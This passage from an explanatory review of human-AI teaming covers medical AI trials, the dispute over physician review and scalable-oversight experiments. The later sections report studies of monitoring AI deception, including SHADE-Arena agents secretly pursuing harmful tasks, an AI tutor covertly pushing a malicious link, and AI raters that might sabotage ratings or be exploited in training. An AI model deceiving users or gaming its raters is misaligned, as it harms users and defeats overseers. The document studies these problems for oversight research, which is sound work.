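| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Recalls per cancer | 2.7 | 95 |

The second radiologist might have noticed some of the 204 cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate the result when they write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. The outcomes for women whose radiologists rejected the alert are also unknown. Rejecting the alert may have spared some healthy women a recall but missed cancers in other women. The researchers plan to find out with two to three years of follow-up.

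They also calculated the results if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the study, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer mammograms to read. A screening programme would still find it hard to accept missing the 20 cancers. The calculation also leaves out any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

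The 17.6% figure is less reliable than MASAI's 29% because PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag in their worklist beforehand. Some used the AI viewer for mammograms tagged normal and their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a convenient zoom function. This left more cancers in the comparison group.

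The researchers had to change their analysis plan to deal with the problem. They gave the most weight to cases that were about equally likely to be read with and without AI, given which radiologists read them and whether they had the tag. Detection rates with and without AI were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000 before the adjustment, and 6.7 and 5.7 after it. Several checks supported the adjustment, though it can't correct for reasons that nobody recorded.

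Overdiagnosis is a bigger concern in PRAIM than in MASAI. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

### Deciding where people look

CAD gave radiologists something extra to check on most mammograms, whereas MASAI and PRAIM use AI mainly to decide where human attention should go. In MASAI, the AI's score determines how many radiologists read a mammogram, and its marks then help them read it. In PRAIM, radiologists see an alert only after they have committed to a judgement that disagrees with the AI's, so the absence of an alert can't make their first search less careful. The "normal" tag can still make that search less careful, and radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms with the tag and 67 seconds on those without it.

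Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to aggregation. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the AI as an independent reader whose results the radiologists could not see. A high enough AI score sent a case to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

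These studies compare whole workflows, so they can't isolate what makes a workflow succeed. In MASAI, the two groups differed in the number of readers, what the readers knew about the risk, whether they saw marks, and whether they were instructed to recall the highest-risk women. Any of these differences could have produced the extra detection. Neither MASAI nor PRAIM had a group whose mammograms only the AI read, so neither can establish complementarity. Archived scores can't fully replace such a group, because the records undercount cancers that only the AI would have found.

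A workflow that depends on a score threshold also needs that threshold kept up to date. Google tested its mammography AI at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, and *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the scores there differed enough from those on archived mammograms to require a new threshold. With an outdated threshold, a hospital using a system like MASAI's could unintentionally send too many cancers to a single reader.

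### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Using AI can also change how well doctors perform without it. During a colonoscopy, software can highlight possible adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that may become cancerous. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which AI raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%.

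In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. They compared the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after, when the doctors routinely used it in other colonoscopies. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

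Because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, it can't confirm the obvious explanation, that doctors had come to depend on the software to catch their attention. Sánchez lists several alternatives, including seasonal variation, a longer-term trend and a change in the mix of patients. Even if AI caused the fall, three months of data can't show whether it lasts, or whether the doctors had lost an ability or merely searched less carefully, which might be easier to reverse. A stronger study would randomly give some centres AI and delay it at others, then test all the doctors without it.

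If the loss of skill is real, it also complicates trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI. Their unaided performance would be worse than before, which would exaggerate the software's benefit. MASAI could have this problem because its 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which. However, the programme had been finding about 5 cancers per 1,000 women before the trial, the same as the group without AI, so a loss of skill is unlikely to explain most of the difference between the groups.

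### Certified software that saved time

Regulators can certify diagnostic software for sale before anyone has shown that it makes doctors more accurate. Prof. Valmed, an assistant built on a large language model, received European certification in March 2025. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on ALLIANCE, a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed released as a preprint by Johannes Knitza and colleagues. Outside routine care, 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three written cases based on published reports of rare diseases. The control group could use any resource except language models, according to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah.

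| | With Prof. Valmed | Usual resources | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | not reported |

Neither difference in accuracy between the two groups of physicians was statistically significant, but the difference in time was. The time saving is unusual, since physicians in the earlier experiments with chest X-rays and GPT-4 took longer with AI than without it. Saving almost two minutes is valuable if the answer would have been the same anyway, but less clearly so when two thirds of the answers are wrong and the physician might have used the time to notice the error.

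The physicians' confidence suggests that many would not have noticed. Among those who had the software, average confidence rose from 39% to 57% after they consulted it, while accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so the gap between the two widened from 17 to 24 percentage points. Knitza and colleagues found signs of substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance. Three difficult cases are too few to predict how the software would perform on a rheumatologist's ordinary patients, many of whom have common diseases.

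### Supervision after launch

Doctors who use a system every day may still not realise how poorly it performs. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes a later evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor sees the model's alerts one patient at a time and never sees a full list of the patients it failed to flag.

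Hospitals could at least monitor how often doctors accept the AI's results. In Knowable Magazine, the radiologist Nina Kottler suggests intervening if a colleague accepts 99 in 100 results from an AI known to be 95% accurate. That would catch some doctors who trust the AI blindly. But a radiologist who accepts 95 in 100 may be rejecting five right answers and accepting all five wrong ones, so a hospital also needs to find out which rejections were correct.

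A regulator could also build supervision into the launch itself. Suppose it allows an AI to prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit, while a physician supervises the AI less closely as it treats more patients:

| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it is issued |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

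These stages can miss rare errors. If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 without an error, the upper limit falls to 0.6%. That may be low enough for acne creams, where most mistakes do little harm, but it would not be for a drug that could kill. If an AI made a dangerous error once in every 1,000 prescriptions, there would be a 61% chance of none in the first 500, and a weekly sample would usually miss later ones.

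The calculation also assumes that the physician recognises every error. A physician who approves a prescription after seeing the AI's choice is in much the same position as the readers in the experiments, who often accepted wrong advice. One hundred approvals could therefore mean that the AI made no mistakes, or that it made some and the physician missed them. The regulator could tell the difference by having a second physician prescribe for some of the same patients without seeing the AI's choice.

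## Pooled analyses and the dispute over physician review

Most experiments on human-AI teams are too small to support firm conclusions on their own, so meta-analyses pool their results to estimate an average effect. These averages are now part of a dispute over whether physicians should keep reviewing the work of AI systems that are more accurate than they are.

### How far teams fall short of the better party

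For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers and kept 74 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes. Experiments on diagnosis and on predicting house prices use different scales, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*:

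*g* = (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation of the scores,

with a slight downward correction for small samples. If teams average 76%, the AI alone scores 80% and the standard deviation is 10 points, *g* is −0.4.

| Experiments | Team compared with human alone | Team compared with the better party |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI stronger than human | +0.74 | −0.54 |
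| Human stronger than AI | same comparison | +0.46 |

On average, human-AI teams did better than humans alone (augmentation) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, so they did not show complementarity. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which would be 2.3 points if the standard deviation were 10 points.

A stronger AI still helped people, apparently more than a weaker one did. Teams with a stronger AI scored 0.74 standard deviations above unaided people and 0.54 below the AI alone, so they closed a little over half of the gap of about 1.3. Where people were stronger than the AI, any improvement on their own score counted as complementarity, so the contrast between gains and losses comes partly from which score the team had to beat. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another reason for the contrast, that people who are better at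 a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI.

The better of people alone and AI alone is a demanding benchmark for other reasons too. Researchers identify it after seeing the results, while a hospital may not know in advance whether its doctors or its software will do better. Choosing the higher score also favours scores raised by chance. Suppose people and an AI are equally accurate, and an experiment measures the AI's accuracy exactly but the people's with a standard error of 2 points. The higher score will then exceed the true accuracy by 0.8 points on average. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a *g* of only 0.08. The bias shrinks as the true gap between people and AI widens, so it can't explain a loss of 0.54.

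Results also varied widely around these averages. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in the comparisons with the better party came from something other than sampling error. The type of task explained part of it. Teams scored 0.27 below the better party when people chose between fixed options and 0.19 above it when people created something, such as a text or an image, though this gain could be due to chance. Diagnosis is mostly a choice between fixed options, while drafting a care plan is closer to creating something.

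### Newer AI and clinical studies

The search ended in June 2023, seven months after the launch of ChatGPT, and most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues checked whether better systems make better partners, using almost entirely different studies, all of generative AI. As of October 2026, teams were 0.53 standard deviations better than humans alone but still 0.35 worse than the human or AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

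*AutoAnalysis* also has weaknesses. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. It includes only peer-reviewed work, so it will lag behind the newest models. One hopeful result is that teams did better against both comparisons when the human and the AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. But researchers did not randomly assign which experiments divided the work, and those that did may have differed in other ways.

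Clinical studies have found similar results. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 such studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams rarely achieve full complementarity. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgement first.

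That second finding is awkward for hospitals that want clinicians to think independently before they see the AI's answer. But when the AI's advice was wrong, the physicians Xu and colleagues studied did worse if they saw it first, so the best order depends on how often the AI errs and how much harm its errors do.

Pooled evidence on language models in particular is very limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified, only two of which could contribute to the estimate for diagnostic accuracy. In the pooled estimate, clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is almost uninformative.

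A combined score for diagnosis and management, based on two studies, was 4.9 percentage points higher with a model (95% confidence interval for the average effect, 0.7 to 9.1). The prediction interval, which estimates where the effect in a new setting might fall, runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Models also improved documentation quality, but factual error rates of roughly 26% to 36% undermined the benefit. As in the individual trials of physicians with language models, teams did not consistently beat the AI alone.

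A wider survey, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), could easily give readers a more favorable impression. It reviewed 140 studies and classed the findings of 86% as positive, but "positive" covered user acceptance and time savings as well as accuracy, and the studies usually compared human-AI collaboration with humans alone. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, 36 also reported a score for the AI alone. Few of the 140 studies measured patient outcomes.

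### Explanations with and without feedback

People in these experiments may have used AI badly because they had no chance to learn how to use it well. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues checked whether participants in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis were told the right answer after each case. Participants in the typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten studies gave feedback in any condition.

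The difference was largest when the AI explained its answers:

| AI gave explanations | Effect sizes | Team compared with the better party | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference, perhaps because people need feedback to learn which explanations to trust.

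The evidence is tentative, as Berger and colleagues say. The estimated gain with feedback is based on 24 effect sizes and could be zero. The evidence for a difference between the two rows is stronger, but none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Studies with feedback may have used easier tasks or more motivated participants. The direction of the result did not change when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other recorded features of the studies, one at a time, but this can't rule out unrecorded differences. In three studies for which they had case-by-case data, participants learned to follow a better AI only when the task offered useful signals about when to do so.

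Such feedback is hard to supply in medicine. A radiologist who wrongly clears a mammogram may learn of the cancer two years later, or never. Hospitals could instead train clinicians on old cases with known outcomes, which would give them the right answer within seconds. It is unclear whether the lessons would carry over to new patients, or how long they would hold after a software update changed the AI's errors.

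### The case against physician review

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians who depend on it lose skill.

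Their most contested claim is that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a physician who stays involved to correct its errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work, perhaps a good deal of it, by 2030.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites three studies in which AI did better than physicians or standard care. In one, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases and ordered cheaper tests, though the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes reached their best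 insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

These studies address only the first step of the argument, that AI can outperform physicians. The second step is that physician review makes a superior AI worse. Emanuel and his co-authors support it with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which included at least 20 medical experiments, and the clinical studies that Liu and colleagues pooled. Emanuel's group attributes the worse performance partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate. About three quarters of studies on the subject have found this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

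They also draw a comparison with chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, no unaided human has beaten an unaided computer since 2005, and by 2017 AI alone was better than the best human-AI teams. But these dates are hard to reconcile with the claim that people become a burden as soon as the machine is reliably better, because they allow for a period of up to 12 years in which computers consistently beat people but teams could still beat computers.

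In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler add what would be the most relevant clinical evidence, a study of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's recommendation then saw the patient, and the physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This counts against physician review only if the physicians read the AI's recommendations, and access alone doesn't establish that they did. If many of them never looked, the study mostly compares AI with unaided physicians.

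Two of the four co-authors have a financial interest in the subject. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a health technology company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai Health, OpenAI and other AI companies. The article acknowledges serious gaps in its evidence. Most of it comes from simulated cases, some recent studies found that physicians did as well as AI or better, and language models can still fail unpredictably when researchers deliberately try to induce errors.

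### Accountability, unusual patients and the rest of the job

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, insists that physicians must stay involved. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. The AMA lists human connection, clinical judgement and the responsible use of technology among physicians' lasting responsibilities. According to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), Whyte also objected that some of the studies cited in the *JAMA* article were simulations and that some contradicted its conclusions. The AMA has an interest in the dispute too, since it represents physicians.

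Robert Wachter, a physician and author whom the *JAMA* article criticises by name, concedes that AI will often beat physicians when someone has already assembled the facts, and that physicians may sometimes get in the way. But he points to the many other things physicians do, and compares them to a hotel doorman, whose job involves more than opening the door. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that physicians' errors kill people, whereas keeping doormen on doesn't.

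Wachter also doubts that AI can get the facts from patients unaided. He cites an Oxford study in which a model diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a written vignette. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were relaying somebody else's symptoms, and that one turned "the worst headache of their life" into a "bad headache". They cite a test with actors playing patients, in which expert physicians rated Google's AMIE favourably for drawing out complaints in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for human physicians. The actors had learned a script, though, so the test does not show how well AMIE would draw out complaints from a confused or frightened patient.

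Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman make the argument about unusual patients in a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which appears in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). (Parsons has no financial interest in the matter, and Rodman has done unrelated work for Google.) They point out that real patients often have several diseases at once, or goals that no trial measured. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine", they write, and somebody has to be accountable for the deviation. They believe that a clinician who is accountable for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

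If they are right, some overrides scored as harmful in experiments may be good care. A physician who prescribes less than the guideline advises, because the patient is frail and dreads side effects, would score lower against a reference standard that follows the guideline. This argument is stronger for treatment than for diagnosis, because a patient's goals don't change whether a scan shows a fracture. The argument also doesn't show that accountable physicians make better choices than an AI that has asked about the patient's goals. Strong and colleagues found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test its effects.

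The AMA's position on liability complicates its case for physician review. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs' AI angst* that in November the AMA called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. One of its examples is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may be unable to verify. It's reasonable not to blame physicians for errors they couldn't detect, but their review doesn't protect patients from those errors, and under the AMA's proposal they would not be liable for the harm.

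Under existing law, a company can benefit from having a physician sign off whether or not the physician catches any errors. In an Alabama case over a death, the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

### Whether the averages cover every form of review

The pooled results give good reason to doubt that a more accurate AI automatically becomes safer when a physician is added, but they can't support the broader claim that physician review in general makes such an AI worse.

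In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate sub-tasks to people and AI in advance. Their four effect sizes average +0.22 relative to the better of the human or AI alone, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.87, which is compatible with a large gain or a sizeable loss. The meta-analysis therefore provides much evidence on review in which the person sees the AI's output first, but very little on other forms, such as an alert that appears after the physician has decided, or a second physician who breaks ties. Vaccaro and colleagues write that their result does not mean combining humans and AI is a bad idea, and they call for better ways of doing it.

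Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, offer a counterexample from outside medicine. They analysed answers that 667 people gave to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model that scored 39% alone, raised people's performance by about 16 percentage points. People also improved on questions the model could not solve alone.

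Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to the 2021 experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which people received fixed advice and could not reply. In those experiments, people with the AI did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. Conversation may explain the contrast, since it lets a person question a doubtful step or supply a missing fact, but the two sets of data also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Conversation also does not always help. Physicians in the first GPT-4 trial could chat freely with the model and gained almost nothing.

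If "consistently superior" means better on average, an AI may still be worse on some identifiable types of case, such as X-rays with chest drains, and having physicians review only those cases could then help. The *JAMA* article itself mentions that some studies found physicians equal or superior on conditions with atypical features.

An average score can also fall while patients become safer. Suppose an AI makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, 20 of them potentially fatal and the rest minor. A reviewing physician corrects 12 of the potentially fatal errors and 100 of the minor ones, but also turns 300 right answers into minor errors. Accuracy drops from 95% to 93.1%, but the review would still be worthwhile if one potentially fatal error is worse than about 17 minor ones. Vaccaro and colleagues say more generally that people may be worth including if they reduce rare but very serious errors,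 and note that many of the experiments they pooled measured only overall accuracy.

The example depends on the physician's own mistakes being harmless. If 12 of the 300 wrong overrides were deadly, the benefit would vanish and only the extra minor errors would remain. Supporters of review therefore need to show that physicians catch more dangerous errors than they introduce, which few studies have enough cases to measure. Those who want to remove physicians need the same data, which would have to come from trials that compare AI alone with several forms of review. According to the *JAMA* article, however, current liability, regulatory and payment rules limit testing of AI alone on real patients.

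## Experiments with people checking the outputs of AI systems

The dispute over physician review also applies to AI developers, who rely on people to judge the outputs of AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers that would earn high ratings. If raters miss an error, the training can reward it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, warn that poor ratings can teach a model to give answers that only look good, such as misleading or flattering ones.

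Developers increasingly use AI systems to rate the outputs of other AI systems. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, still expect people to be needed, because an AI rater that is better than people on average may be worse on some kinds of output, and a model in training could learn to exploit its weaknesses. A very capable AI rater might even sabotage the ratings. People are also the authority on what they want. Bridgers, in an online discussion of *Human-AI Complementarity*, gives the example of a constitution, a set of written principles for an AI to follow. An AI could draft it from people's stated views, and people's objections to the draft might then reveal values the AI had missed or exceptions people had forgotten to mention.

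Using AI to help people supervise AI is called amplified oversight, or scalable oversight. Three studies have tested whether people and AI complement each other in this work. Rishub Jain helped lead all three, so they are not independent, but their similar methods make them fairly easy to compare.

### Routing doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, was that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. The researchers treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct answer.

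The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this task. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, copies the most relevant quotes, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33 runs per sentence on average. They took the most common verdict among these runs, and the AI's confidence was the share of them that agreed with it. If 20 of 33 runs gave the verdict "accurate", its confidence was 61%.

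The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, were individually right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time.

The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the people's vote otherwise. This sent 280 sentences to people. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. People also found these sentences harder than average, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's did. The benefit of any such rule over the AI alone is

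gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them).

Here the gain from complementarity is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or 1.6 points, which takes the team from 87.7% to 89.3%. This slightly overstates the gain, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they report the result on. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on that particular choice.

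### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 sentences on which its confidence was low. The AI was less accurate on these sentences than the people it would be assisting, so it seemed unlikely to help. They divided a pool of raters into ten groups. One worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's output: its search results, the quotes it had picked out as evidence, its reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence. One group saw a "debate" between two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

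| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

*Figures are for individual raters. The 45% is calculated from the rest of its row.*

Only the display of search results with evidence significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did not lower accuracy when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped much more when the AI was right, but lowered accuracy so much when it was wrong that the overall gain was not statistically significant. Experiments with physicians found the same pattern for written explanations. A verdict shown with a confidence score also made raters significantly less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, even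 though they had been told the score was low. The debate and the bare search results made no clear difference either way. Raters may have ignored them, and the debate was twice as long as any other display.

The evidence display probably worked because an AI can find the right web page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Software had checked that every quote appeared word for word in the search results, so raters didn't have to trust the AI to quote accurately. They still had to reach their own verdict, which gave them a chance to avoid the AI's mistake. When the AI was right, its quotes spared them from searching for the evidence themselves. This supports the idea that explanations are most useful when a reader can check them without trusting the model.

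Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, and many of the wrong verdicts may have come with sound quotes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that bad evidence is harmless. Raters might well have believed a myth if the AI had quoted three websites that all repeated it.

The best display also depends on which cases people receive. On sentences where the AI was more confident, people did better with some of the fuller displays than with evidence alone, as we'd expect if the AI's verdicts were usually right. But the AI alone did even better on those sentences, so the fuller displays weren't useful in the system.

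### When raters gain practice

To test how much evidence could improve the whole system, the researchers collected more ratings with the evidence display and took majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%.

Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% came from practice, though. The 89.3% used votes from the first round of the study. The 91.3% used votes from a later round that was open to everyone who had taken part before. In a final round, with raters who had more practice still, unassisted individuals scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. By then the evidence display had almost nothing left to add:

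| Who decided the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% |
| Practised raters, unassisted | 90.3% |
| Practised raters with search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Practised raters with evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Practised raters with all of these and confidence | 88.9% |

Practised raters without help therefore achieved about half of the two-point gain. The rounds had different numbers of votes per sentence, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gain came from practice and how much from the display, and Jain and colleagues accept that practice may have contributed. The rise from 67.3% to 73.3% in the earlier experiment is better evidence for the display, because separate groups worked over the same few days.

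With less practised raters, the benefits and harms of the fullest display had roughly cancelled out. With more practised raters, it lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A plausible explanation is that skilled raters gain less when the AI is right, because they would often have been right anyway, but can still be misled by a persuasive wrong verdict.

Effort may have a similar effect to practice. In a side experiment, the researchers offered to double raters' pay if they were at least 80% accurate. Among raters working without assistance, the offer raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI got wrong. The advantage of the evidence display shrank to 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The offer did not stop raters from following the AI's wrong verdicts.

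Jain and colleagues compared rounds rather than following individuals, so the raters may not all have learned, and the better ones may have been more likely to come back. Either way, a display that helps a developer's current raters could hold back the raters it has next year, and a rule for deferring to people that treats their skill as fixed would not adjust.

### Nine sources instead of one

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on a wider range of tasks than fact-checking single sentences. (This is not the Xu who led the dermatology experiments.) The 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered graduate-level science, logic puzzles, long stories, facts to look up on the web, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and 420 people from Prolific answered the questions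 without assistance.

The researchers left one source out of the routing tests because the AI was right on 98.3% of its questions. They used part of the remaining 1,586 questions to set the routing thresholds and 952 to test them. On the test questions, the AI alone scored 68.9% and a majority vote of people scored 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, better than the AI alone. The researchers estimate that their study had a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

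People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so the oracle ceiling, the accuracy from always picking the right answer when either had it, was about 78%. The accuracies of people and the AI imply that the AI was right and people wrong on about 28% of questions. People could therefore have spoiled about three correct AI answers for every AI error they could have corrected, and a router would have had to tell these cases apart.

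The AI's confidence was little help in doing so. On 122 test questions where its confidence was among the lowest, the AI scored 37.7% and a vote of unassisted people scored 35.2%. By the formula above, sending all of these questions to people would have made the team slightly worse. Low confidence here mostly marked questions that were hard for everyone, whereas in the fact-checking study it marked sentences that were hard for the AI but manageable for people.

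On these 122 questions, Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own. People gained 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and 5.3 when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, 61% of people adopted its suggestion.

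A second method broke each question into smaller ones. The AI answered the parts it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the AI assembled a final answer. This seemed to help with questions that required looking up several facts, but the method failed on all 17 deception transcripts. In one, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link while they chatted about gardening. The AI answering the question divided it into ten smaller ones about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so good answers to them could not have corrected the final answer.

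### Confidence and deception

The most troubling result for routing was on deception. Xu and colleagues measured how well 39 versions of the AI's confidence score separated its right answers from its wrong ones on 306 transcripts. All 39 had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance. On a mixture of all the tasks, the best version reached 0.81.

Recalibration can't solve this. It could make the AI's scores match its accuracy, but the scores still wouldn't help a router choose which transcripts to send to a person.

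The result may partly reflect faulty labels. About a third of the transcripts came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an AI agent does an ordinary job while secretly pursuing a harmful second task. GPT-5-mini was right on only 59% of these, often with high confidence, and they lowered the AUROC the most. But Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as innocent if the agent finished its main job and did not complete the secret one. If an agent tried to steal data and failed, its transcript would count as innocent, and an AI that confidently called it suspicious would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues, who used the same test, later read a transcript where a model's "suspicious" verdict had apparently misled raters, and found that it did contain the data theft the model had described.

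People and the AI seemed to catch different kinds of deception. In transcripts with a hidden agenda, people noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links and code. Xu and colleagues suggested routing manipulation to people and technical threats to the AI. Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into instructions for a language model that chose who should answer each question in their new study, but the patterns did not carry over reliably to the new questions. On average, this routing did about one point worse than the AI alone, a difference that could be chance. It gained about five points on one deception dataset and lost about seven on questions about culture.

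### A larger test on safety tasks

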